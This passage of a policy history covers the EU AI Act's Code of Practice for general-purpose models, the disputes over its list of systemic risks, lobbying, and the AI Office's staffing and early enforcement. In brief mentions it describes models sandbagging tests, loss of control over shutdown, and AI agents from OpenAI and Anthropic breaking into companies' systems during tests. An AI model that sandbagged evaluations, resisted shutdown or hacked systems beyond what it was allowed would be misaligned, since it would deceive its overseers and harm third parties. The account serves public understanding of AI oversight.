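For every risk on the Code's mandatory list, a signatory has to work out how the harm could happen, test the model for it, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable before releasing the model. For other risks, it first decides whether they are systemic. The call had asked working group 2 to start from a list that the AI Office would propose.

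The first draft, of 14 November 2024, listed six systemic risks. The law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*, names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offences, loss of control over autonomous models, large-scale manipulation or disinformation, and large-scale discrimination.

Rights groups already thought the balance was wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) complained that the list favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over current risks to fundamental rights for which there was evidence. The company Hugging Face similarly argued in its *EU AI Act* comments that providers would put a lot of effort into some of the categories and too little into risks with better evidence.

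The second draft, of 19 December, split the list into "systemic risks", which providers had to assess, and "additional risks for consideration". Large-scale discrimination stayed in the first group, but most other risks to fundamental rights moved to the second, along with risks to public security and infrastructure.

The third draft, of 11 March 2025, also moved discrimination to the risks "for potential consideration", which the drafters' summary of changes described as risks that providers "may choose to assess". A provider had to look at discrimination only if it judged the risk to be reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The remaining list of mandatory risks was close to the one in the final version.

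### The objections of legislators and rights groups

On 25 March, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow the law through a code, and said the trilogue negotiators had never meant to make addressing these risks voluntary. Seven of them were current or former members of Parliament, from the centre-right to the Greens. The eighth, Carme Artigas, had led the negotiations for the Council during the Spanish presidency, so both institutions that adopted the Act were represented among the signatories. Dragoș Tudorache, who had been co-rapporteur with Benifei, did not sign.

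They argued that the Code had confused the question of which models carry systemic risk with the question of which risks their providers must assess. The Act identifies the models by their capabilities or reach. In the critics' view, providers of those models must then assess all the risks the Act names, including risks to fundamental rights. They compared the Act to the Digital Services Act, which requires a very large platform to assess a fixed set of risks once the Commission has designated it. They also cited the EU Court of Justice, which has held that only the legislature can settle a law's essential rules.

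Rights groups made the same point. CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter, objected that the draft also made it voluntary to assess risks from child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. Lazaro Cabrera, Harris and Caroli's *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* accused the drafters of "faulty logic". Laura Caroli had worked on the Act as a Parliament staffer, and her two co-authors were members of the Code's working groups.

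The drafters and their defenders had several reasons for the change. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) took on two of them:

- **Easy compliance.** The Code should build on safety frameworks that many companies already use. The letter replied that only one of the company frameworks cited with the third draft set out to deal properly with human rights and child abuse material, and that Google's and Meta's omitted bias altogether. Copying existing practice would therefore copy its gaps.
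- **The place where harm occurs.** Discrimination arises more clearly in finished products, such as a recruitment tool, so the makers of those products are better placed to prevent it. The signatories answered that such risks arise in the model too, and that the Act requires providers to deal with all systemic risks.

The drafters relied mainly on the Act's definition of systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" (Article 3(65)). In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the nine chairs and vice-chairs of the safety groups called that wording the core of the definition. They had assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, and they asked the Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They also mentioned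 "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", without saying which.

The drafters' reading has a sound basis in the text. Article 3(65) applies the phrase "high-impact capabilities" to the risk, while Benifei and his co-signatories treated it as a test for the model alone. Discrimination is hard to describe as specific to the most capable models, because a small, old model can discriminate against job applicants. Helping a novice to make a pathogen may well be specific to them.

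However, the same article lists fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk can harm, and the Act's recital 110 gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example. If discrimination could never qualify as a systemic risk, those words would have little purpose. The drafters were also not quite consistent, because they kept manipulation on the mandatory list even though small models can also produce propaganda. A paper announced in Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* attributes the problem to unclear and redundant terms in the definition, such as "high-impact" and "significant impact". Because the legislators' definition was ambiguous, the drafters had to choose an interpretation.

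### The final list

The experts published the final text on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline. It requires signatories to identify systemic risks in two ways. They must always include four "specified" risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents easier or more harmful, for example by giving malicious people knowledge they lacked.
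- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

They must also compile their own list of other possible risks under five headings taken from the Act, including fundamental rights. For this they must draw on a set of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, democratic processes, child abuse material and intimate images. They then keep only the risks that meet all three parts of the definition: the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant effect on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale.

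| Version | Large-scale discrimination | Most other fundamental-rights risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Always assessed | Not a separate item on the list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Always assessed | For consideration |
| Third draft, March 2025 | For potential consideration | For potential consideration |
| Final text, July 2025 | Provider must consider it, then decide whether it is systemic | Same as discrimination |

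The legislators and rights groups therefore recovered part of what they had lost in March. A provider must now consider discrimination, but it need not do anything more under the safety chapter if it concludes that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. It can't set aside loss of control in this way, because that risk is on the mandatory list. Harmful manipulation is also on the list, and its definition refers to damage to democratic processes and the exploitation of people because of protected characteristics, so the list includes some of the rights groups' concerns.

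Brando Benifei, the first signatory of the March letter, met the AI Office's experts on the day he sent it and came away hopeful. In July he and Michael McNamara, who co-chaired the Parliament's working group on the Act, welcomed the Code as timely and practical, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

### The investigation into company influence

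Shortly before the final text was due, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate lobbying, published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation into the drafting. They interviewed insiders, many of them anonymously, and analysed lobbying papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. They concluded that large technology companies had privileged access and used it to weaken the Code.

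There is strong evidence that model providers had special access to the chairs, and the Commission's documents confirm part of it. The AI Office invited providers to separate workshops with the chairs. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justified this by noting that the Code is mainly addressed to providers. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend. The AI Office had promised them minutes, but the investigators' sources said they never arrived.

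Everyone else took part in large online meetings. They submitted questions beforehand through an app, where others could vote on them, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. During the meetings, participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

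In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers were outnumbered, but they could speak directly to the chairs, so they did not need many allies in meetings where nobody could speak. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain interpreted the process more generously, as a compromise in which the AI Office gave providers direct access and also included civil society, which the Act did not require.

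The investigators also looked at Wavestone, Intellera and the think tank CEPS, the consultants who supported the AI Office. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award while it was working on the Code. Accenture, a partner of several AI companies, had bought Intellera. CEPS's corporate members, which included Google, Meta and Microsoft, pay it €15,000 to €30,000 a year. According to insiders, the consultants mostly organised meetings and correspondence, but they also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but may be politically problematic. The investigators did not show that the consultants had slanted any summary.

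The strongest evidence cited that companies changed the text concerns discrimination. After the second draft, Google and Microsoft argued in identical wording that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move to the optional group, and the third draft moved it. The identical wording shows that the two companies coordinated with each other, but not that the drafters made the change because of them, and no drafter has said so. Still, the request came before the change and matches it precisely, which the Future of Life Institute cannot show for most of its own requests.

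The copyright chapter was softened at the same time as the rules on catastrophic risk, though different people wrote it. The second draft would have required companies to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected, and the third draft required only "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". One participant from a non-profit said that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was nothing compared with its resistance on copyright. The AI safety background of some of the other drafters can't explain why the copyright chapter was softened, because it had nothing to do with catastrophic risk and its two drafters were law professors.

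The investigators looked only at corporate influence and did not ask who funded the drafters' institutions. One of their sources, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, said the Commission was trying to be business-friendly but was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech". He also described heavy pressure from the Trump administration not to enforce regulation.

### American pressure and Meta's refusal

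The American government also opposed the Code. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned Europe against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies (Meyer 2025, *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*). The same month, President Trump issued an order threatening tariffs on countries that taxed or fined such companies. In late April, Bloomberg reported that the American mission to the EU had written to the Commission, calling the Code too burdensome and urging a pause in applying the Act.

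That letter came after the third draft, so it can't explain the removal of discrimination from the mandatory list, but Vance's speech came before the draft. Benifei told Meyer that there was pressure from the United States, but that it would be naive to expect concessions to satisfy the Trump administration. The Commission was also under pressure at home to cut regulation. Virkkunen had promised in Paris that the Code would not create "any extra burden", a week after criticism from Meta and Google.

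Meta refused to sign the Code even though its rules had been softened. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code's "over-reach" would throttle the development of advanced models in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Google signed, although Google warned that the Code risked slowing down AI in Europe. Meta's refusal suggests that companies did not get everything they wanted in the text. But the possibility that companies would refuse may still have affected the drafting, because a code without major signatories would have been of little use. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters didn't want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

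*The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, defends the Code. It argues that the Code clarified the world's most comprehensive AI law and gave other governments a model for making decisions about AI democratically. It also points out that most big companies signed despite their protests. The claim about democracy is overstated, because the AI Office apparently withheld the minutes of the provider workshops from the other participants. Chatham House does recommend that the AI Office publish a frank account of the process, including which meetings should have been open.

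### Safety specialists, companies or the wording of the Act?

The Act and earlier international agreements best explain which four risks are on the mandatory list. Weapons, hacking and loss of control were already in the negotiators' draft in December 2023, nine months before the AI Office appointed any of the experts, and recital 110 also mentions disinformation and democratic processes. Under the call, the drafters had to take account of the G7's code of conduct, which covers several of the same dangers. Some leading companies had similar lists in their own safety policies. Almost any group of experts would have chosen similar risks. The AI safety community therefore influenced the list mostly through those earlier texts, before the drafting began.

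The drafters put discrimination on the mandatory list in November 2024 and made it optional in March 2025, but the wording of Article 3(65) was the same on both dates. Something else must have led them to read the definition more narrowly. The most likely cause is company lobbying, in a political climate that favoured deregulation, with the drafters then using the definition as a respectable legal reason. They may instead have changed their minds after closer legal analysis, which would fit their statement about legal constraints.

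The theory that safety specialists pushed discrimination aside to make room for their own concerns is weaker. The same people had put discrimination on the mandatory list in the first draft, or had at least kept it there if the AI Office proposed it. Keeping it would not have required removing loss of control. No public record shows an AI safety group asking for discrimination to be removed. Still, specialists in extreme risk may have found a narrow definition natural, and the drafters firmly defended one in their July 2025 statement. A group with more human rights lawyers might have resisted the companies for longer.

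The specialists' influence is easier to see in the Code's rules for assessing risks. The chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires testers to guard against "sandbagging", when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. It also gives testers access to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards and describes 20 working days as appropriate for most tests. Few lobbyists or lawyers would have thought of these provisions, which draw on knowledge of how advanced models are tested.

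The chapter also requires evaluations by independent outsiders, unless the new model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company fails to appoint qualified evaluators. The Future of Life Institute had wanted the Code to require independent testing, and the Act's negotiators had rejected a stricter version in 2023. This is the clearest case of an AI safety group getting something in the Code that it had not got in the Act. However, nobody has shown that the Institute's request led to this requirement, and Anderljung and some other drafters already worked on methods for evaluating advanced models.

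The AI Office's original proposal for the risk list and the minutes of the provider workshops would probably show who first suggested removing discrimination from the list and what reasons they gave.

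## The AI Office and its outside experts, 2024 to 2026

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules spelled out in the Code on developers such as OpenAI and Google. Its safety unit, Unit A3, which deals with systemic risk, does most of this work. In June 2026 the Commission appointed the scientific panel and the advisory forum, which advise the Office from outside.

### The safety unit

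The unit had 37 officials in the week before it gained its powers, according to ot.gr, a Greek business news site summarising a Politico report. Some months earlier, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen had told the Parliament that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported.

The unit had no head of its own from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so Lucilla Sioli, who runs the whole AI Office, filled in. On 19 December, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the job had gone to an official with two decades of experience in digital policy. Delescluse, who had worked on telecoms policy, roaming charges and the distribution of EU technology funding, started in January 2026. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety, according to tportal, a Croatian site that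 summarised the same Politico report.

The unit had no permanent head throughout the drafting of the Code, so the Office's technical staff and the outside chairs probably had more freedom than usual when they worked on questions such as how to test for loss of control.

The Commission does not publish the names of junior officials, but a few are known. Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* names Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the American think tank RAND, as the unit's first staff member. Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the British government's AI Security Institute, and Simon Möller from Google. Wout Schellaert, who tested models for OpenAI as a contractor in 2023, joined in early 2025 and has since left.

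The Office recruited 27 "technology specialists" in two rounds in 2024. Its job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, lightly taxed, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. Recruits must be EU citizens, and hiring takes months. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, also described an unwritten wish to balance nationalities. In 2025, at least two people left the Office for the British institute, which had about 250 staff at the time and can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs.

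Someone who knows how to test advanced models, holds an EU passport and accepts a fraction of the market salary probably already cares about the subject. Many such people will have learned their trade in the AI safety community, because much of the work on catastrophic risk took place there before governments became interested.

Transformer's article quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, who wanted the Office to hire more people. It discloses that the Institute is a donor to the article's publisher. People outside the Institute also considered the Office understaffed. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people.

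At the end of July, Fortune (2026) carried a news agency report that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The Commission confirmed the same week that it was looking for contract agents, who are temporary employees, for two of the Office's six units. These agents would add substantially to the Office's staff during 2027. If these are the same posts that Fortune reported, most of the new people were not there when enforcement began.

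### What changed on 2 August 2026

Before August the unit could ask a company for information but could not punish a refusal, as it now can. Delescluse told an event in London earlier in 2026 that his unit was already in dialogue with most providers.

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can now order a provider to hand over documents. If the documents do not settle the matter, Article 92 lets it conduct its own evaluation of the model or commission an independent one with access to source code (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Under Article 93 it can then demand corrective measures, though it needs a serious and well-founded concern to demand measures against a systemic risk. It can also interview a company's employees, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

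The maximum fine is 3% of a company's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm site WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The 3% ceiling therefore does little to protect small companies, because €15 million is more than 3% of any turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Officials in the safety unit can decide which questions to ask a company and how to interpret its test results, but only the full Commission can impose fines. The officials' views matter most at the start of a case, when someone has to choose which company and risk to examine.

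### The claim about effective altruism

On 25 March 2026 an article in MLex, a news service for lawyers and lobbyists, made the staff's views a public issue. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that "many officials" in the safety unit have links to effective altruism. He added that the movement's focus on catastrophe "holds increasing sway" and could affect how the Commission regulates AI companies. He contrasted this focus with a tradition of AI ethics based on human rights.

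Only subscribers can read the full MLex article. The free opening gives no names or numbers and does not define "link". The Commission does not appear to have responded to the article publicly.

A "link" could mean at least four things:

- the official considers himself or herself an effective altruist;
- the official once went to the movement's conferences or wrote on its forum;
- the official once held a job or fellowship that one of its donors paid for;
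- the official still receives money from such a donor, or expects a job with one of its grantees.

Only the last gives an outsider continuing leverage over the official. The first concerns belief, and the second may show only curiosity. The third is probably common in a field with so few donors.

The four known names are too few to show whether "many" is right for a unit of 37. Two of the four had worked for AI companies and one for a government, and a post at Oxford or RAND does not by itself make someone an effective altruist. Still, the claim is plausible given the sort of person likely to apply, and Bertuzzi evidently had good sources in the Office, since he had already reported Delescluse's appointment correctly.

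His second claim, about a catastrophe-focused agenda, fits later events. In August Virkkunen told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the EU regarded losing control of AI as one of the most serious security risks (Cakirtekin, 2026, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*). On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents, ways of monitoring models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

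But by then OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and regulators with no interest in effective altruism would have wanted to discuss the break-in. It cannot explain what Bertuzzi described in March, four months earlier, but the unit's legal task might. The Commission set the unit up to deal with systemic risk, and loss of control was already on the Code's mandatory list, so an official who spends most of the week on loss of control may just be doing the job.

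A fairer test of Bertuzzi's claim would be how the unit treats risks that are in the Act but not on the mandatory list, such as discrimination. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists threats to fundamental rights alongside weapons, loss of control, hacking and manipulation. If the unit's requests to companies turned out to cover only the other four, the claim would look much stronger.

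### The scientific panel

The Commission invited applications for the panel from 16 June to 14 September 2025 and appointed the members on 1 June 2026, two months before it could enforce the rules on general-purpose AI. Members serve for two years and can be reappointed. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), each country in the EU or the European Economic Area should have between one and three members if suitable people apply, and these countries together must have at least four-fifths of the seats. On the published list, 49 of the 60 members are nationals of those countries.

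Kai Zenner, who works for Voss, had argued against national quotas. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) doubted that every small country had someone who understood the most advanced models. He wanted people who had tested such models without working for the companies that developed them. Such people often come from AI safety organisations, so following his advice would have brought more of that community onto the panel, even if those choosing the members didn't share its politics.

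The community is well represented on the panel. The Center for AI Safety, the charity behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk, announced that its researcher Mantas Mazeika had a seat and called the members "carefully selected" (CAIS, 2026). Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI is also a member, as is Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI, the non-profit that organised the London event where Delescluse spoke. The panel nominated Nicolas Moës as its vice-chair. He has been executive director of The Future Society, a grantee of the Future of Life Institute.

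The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Two other members also work there and two more used to, according to the University of Cambridge. Four of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the Code are also on the panel: Anderljung, Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Céline Castets-Renard. They now advise on applying a text they helped write, so they know it well but are not in a good position to find fault with it.

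Most of the other members are harder to classify. The Commission says most of the 60 work in academia. ELLIS (2026), a European network of machine-learning researchers, says ten of them belong to it. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome studies disinformation and polarisation. In an interview for Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l'AI*, he named reliability as a central problem, asking under what conditions people can safely delegate a task to an AI system. That question applies to hospital software as much as to a model that might escape control.

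The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office about a model. A simple majority of the members must vote for one, or 31 people if all 60 seats are filled. The Office normally has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. It may ask for more information first, and it must inform the member states' AI Board before it acts.

The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider. The member leading the task needs the approval of a third of the panel (20 people) and must show that the task would be impossible without the information. The Office can still refuse. If the provider supplies the information, only the lead member and up to two colleagues may see it.

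A small group of like-minded members could not issue an alert alone, but it could choose what to put to the others for a vote, because any members may prepare an alert on their own initiative. The Commission pays experts only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so members who draft an alert without being asked are not paid for it, just as the Code's chairs were not paid for their work.

### Outside evaluators

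The Commission can hire outside experts, including members of the panel, to evaluate a model on its behalf. If it chooses a panel member, it has to consider whether the work could affect the expert's independence in a task they already have on the panel. If it could, another member takes over that task. The regulation covers only the panel, so it contains no such rule for a company or non-profit with an evaluation contract.

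The Commission's press release on the two advisory bodies and its pages about them do not name any evaluation contractors. The names matter because few organisations test advanced models, and they have few sources of income. A non-profit that tests a model for the Commission may depend mainly on grants from a safety donor, which might lead a critic to expect harsh results. The company that made the model may also have paid the non-profit to test an earlier one, which might lead a critic to expect lenient results. Judging either suspicion would require the contract notices and the contractor's accounts.

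### The advisory forum

The forum advises on the whole Act, including technical standards, and its members can openly represent an interest. The Commission chose 174 of them from more than 700 applicants in civil society, universities and industry. Five bodies have permanent seats: the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity, and the three European standards organisations. The forum first met on 19 June 2026.

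Only 36 of the Advisory Forum's 174 members represent non-profit organisations, according to *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). ECNL, which has a seat itself, objected that a fifth of the seats was too few because the Act requires a balanced membership. Its figure doesn't separate AI safety organisations from rights groups, so it can't be used to compare how many seats each got. Some institutions have people on both bodies. The Spanish research centre TECNALIA (2026), for example, announced one member of each.

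Rights groups had pressed for the Advisory Forum for months. In April 2026, 35 organisations and researchers, including Amnesty International and the consumer organisation BEUC, published an open letter asking the AI Office for a timetable for setting it up (EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026)). Applications had closed the previous September. The signatories wrote that talks about prohibited uses and fundamental rights were meanwhile taking place mainly between the EU institutions and groups already based in Brussels.

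The delay affected AI safety specialists and rights groups differently. The scientific panel was just as late, but safety specialists could already give their views through the Code's working groups and, if Bertuzzi is right, through colleagues in the safety unit. The forum was the only formal channel the Act guaranteed to rights groups, and it opened after negotiators had agreed on the Digital Omnibus.

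### The independence rules

Different rules apply to the panel and to the Office's staff. Article 68 of the Act requires panel members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. It also forbids them to seek or take instructions from anyone (text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). Article 10 of the Commission's regulation explains what independence means in practice. The Office's staff come under the EU's Staff Regulations, which apply to all the institutions and contain no rules specific to AI.

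| | Scientific panel | AI Office officials |
|---|---|---|
| Main rules | Article 68 of the Act; Article 10 of Regulation 2025/454 | Articles 11 and 11a of the Staff Regulations |
| Instructions | None from anyone | None from anyone outside their institution |
| Forbidden ties | A job or contract with an AI provider that could affect independence | Handling a matter in which they have a personal interest that could impair independence |
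| Shares | Not mentioned | No holding large enough to impair independence in companies the institution supervises |
| What they declare | Any interest that could compromise independence or reasonably seem to, including relatives' interests | Conflicts of interest, before recruitment and whenever one arises |
| Can the public see it? | Yes | Generally no |

Panel members who break their rules can lose their seats, and officials who break theirs can be disciplined. Neither set of rules mentions philanthropic grants.

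A candidate for the panel might have left an AI company three years ago but still own €300,000 of its shares. Owning shares is not a job and, on a plain reading, not the sort of contract that Article 10 covers. The Commission could still reject the candidate, because Article 68 requires independence in general terms. If it accepts the candidate, it has to publish the declaration of interests, and it can keep the member away from tasks that concern the company. The secretariat, which the AI Office shares with the Commission's research centre, is responsible for spotting such conflicts. A Commission official with the same shares would probably have to sell them, because the Commission supervises the company.

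The second case is an academic whose institute gets 80% of its income from a foundation that wants strict rules on AI. The foundation does not provide AI, so nothing in Article 10 excludes the academic. Because the grant goes to the institute, the academic might in good faith think it is not a personal interest. But experts must declare anything that could reasonably seem to compromise their independence, and a salary that depends on one donor surely qualifies. Once the tie is public, others can take it into account. The rules would treat the academic much the same if Google paid for the institute, as long as Google had no contract with the academic personally. They are stricter about companies only when the expert personally has the tie. An expert could lose the seat over a consultancy with Google, but would only have to declare one with the foundation.

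The third case is an official who once held a fellowship funded by an effective altruist donor. The fellowship is over, so the official has no financial interest to declare unless the donor still pays them something or has promised them a job. The Commission should have asked about conflicts before recruiting the official, but the answers stay in a personnel file. The rules rightly allow the appointment, since a ban on everyone with a past grant would exclude many of the people who know how to test these models. This case is probably the most common of the "links" that Bertuzzi had in mind, but outsiders know least about it because the interests of officials who open investigations, unlike those of the panel, are not public.

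The Irish Council for Civil Liberties had asked for something stricter. Its 2024 letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, argued that conflicts of interest on the panel would be impossible to manage and that the Commission had to keep them out altogether. The letter cited a March 2024 judgment in a case about a medicine to show that companies can get a decision overturned when the experts behind it were not objectively impartial. An AI company facing a fine of several hundred million euros would look for such a flaw.

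The letter dealt only with money from AI companies. Its reasoning would also apply to the institute that depends on one foundation's grants, since a company's lawyers could question that academic's impartiality too. Zenner took the opposite view. He wrote that the best researchers often have some tie to industry, and that this need not be a problem if enough members have none and the panel is impartial as a group. His approach is more practical, but it works only if the members' ties are varied. If many of them depended on the same few donors, the panel would not be impartial as a group.

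### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 to simplify the EU's digital laws. The part on AI was mostly about high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring or medical devices. The rules for these systems were originally due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the type of system.

A round of talks on the package collapsed in the spring of 2026 because the centre-right in the Parliament, backed by Germany, wanted machinery and medical devices to follow their own sectoral laws instead of the AI Act. This dispute nearly defeated the package, and AI safety groups were not involved in it. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, called the EU rules a "corset" on industrial AI. His coalition partners, the Social Democrats, lobbied against him, according to Politico and Euractiv reports cited in Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI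 Act Newsletter #101*.

In May, negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products by a year, to August 2028. They also agreed to ban AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. Brussels Signal (2026) links the ban to public anger over images made with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot.

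Rights groups lost more than AI safety groups did. The postponed rules protect people such as job applicants from biased hiring tools, while the duties for general-purpose models remained unchanged and on schedule. Signatories of the April letter also complained that the Commission had tested its ideas in "reality checks" with a small group drawn mainly from industry. Rights groups did make one gain when lawmakers added a ban on one kind of abuse.

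That result has a simpler explanation than the safety groups' lobbying. The duties already applied, most of the big developers had signed the Code, and European manufacturers, who pushed hardest for relief, had little to gain from easing the rules for OpenAI. Because of the delay, the rules on large models were the first major part of the Act that the AI Office had to enforce, together with the bans and some transparency rules.

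### The first months of enforcement

The powers took effect while the Commission was dealing with break-ins by AI models. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies, also during tests. Commission officials said both developers had told them before going public. The officials were still deciding whether to "follow up more formally", according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

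AI safety groups wanted the Commission to act quickly. SaferAI co-wrote a letter asking Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI said in an interview for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted regulators to focus on the few companies with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident.

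Like the safety groups, the European Digital SME Alliance wanted action, and it complained that Europe had met the Hugging Face break-in with silence. As in 2023, its members have an interest in the largest developers bearing the cost of regulation. OpenAI's head of European policy, Tom Duff Gordon, said only that the company had worked closely with the EU on applying the Act and would keep doing so.

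The Commission also had to consider how the US government would react. Days before the powers took effect, it had announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, and President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. The first large fine under the AI Act would almost certainly have been against an American company too.

By mid-September the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said when journalists asked about a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development of the most advanced models. Regnier would not say whether the EU wanted faster or slower development. He said companies had to prove their services were safe, and that the EU had access to most of the latest models, which its cybersecurity agency was helping to test (Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην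 Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*).

Voss, a member of von der Leyen's own party, said on a Politico podcast that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's way of working did not suit such a fast-changing technology. Uuk (2026) summarises his remarks in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, along with a *New York Times* investigation based on more than 20 interviews. The newspaper found that tight budgets and staff shortages had hampered enforcement, and that the technical knowledge it requires was still being built up. The Future of Life Institute, which employs Uuk and publishes the newsletter, has long wanted a stronger AI Office, but the criticism it reported came from a conservative politician and an American newspaper.

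The *New York Times* also pointed to a legal problem that more staff would not solve. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Writing in the spring about Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities, Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain had argued that the rules on systemic risk cover a model's whole life, including its training, if the developer plans to sell it in the EU. That reading would let the Commission investigate what happens inside a laboratory before release. Without it, the law that the AI safety community helped to bring about might not cover the accidents that worry the community most.

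Even with full access, the Office may struggle to judge what it sees. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that companies still decide what counts as safe, what makes a test conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification that would require companies to disclose these decisions but would not restrict what they decide. Hungary has gone further, proposing to place EU safety teams inside the laboratories. Those teams would have to come from a unit of about 40 people or from the small group of outside specialists whose independence is already disputed.

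## The dispute over independence, 2025 to 2026

MLex's March 2026 article about the safety unit's staff was part of a longer argument over whether the AI safety community gives independent advice. Rights groups had criticised the community's priorities for years, and in September 2026 the US government began attacking effective altruism by name. The rights groups want stricter rules for AI companies, while the Trump administration wants as few rules as possible.

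### Does the money draw attention away from present harm?

AlgorithmWatch, a rights group that investigates automated decision-making, argued in September 2025 that it does. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that AI may bring serious long-term risks but object to how effective altruists, particularly longtermists, rank them. Longtermists believe that the effects of our actions on the far future should dominate decisions today.

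The ranking multiplies a probability by the number of lives at stake. Suppose a policy has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction, and extinction would prevent 10 trillion future lives. The policy's expected benefit is 10 million lives, a thousand times that of a hospital certain to save 10,000 people. If the chance is really one in a billion, the policy's expected benefit only equals the hospital's. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart for an event that has never happened. Loi and colleagues point out that such estimates come from expert opinion, not observed frequencies, and call the result false precision.

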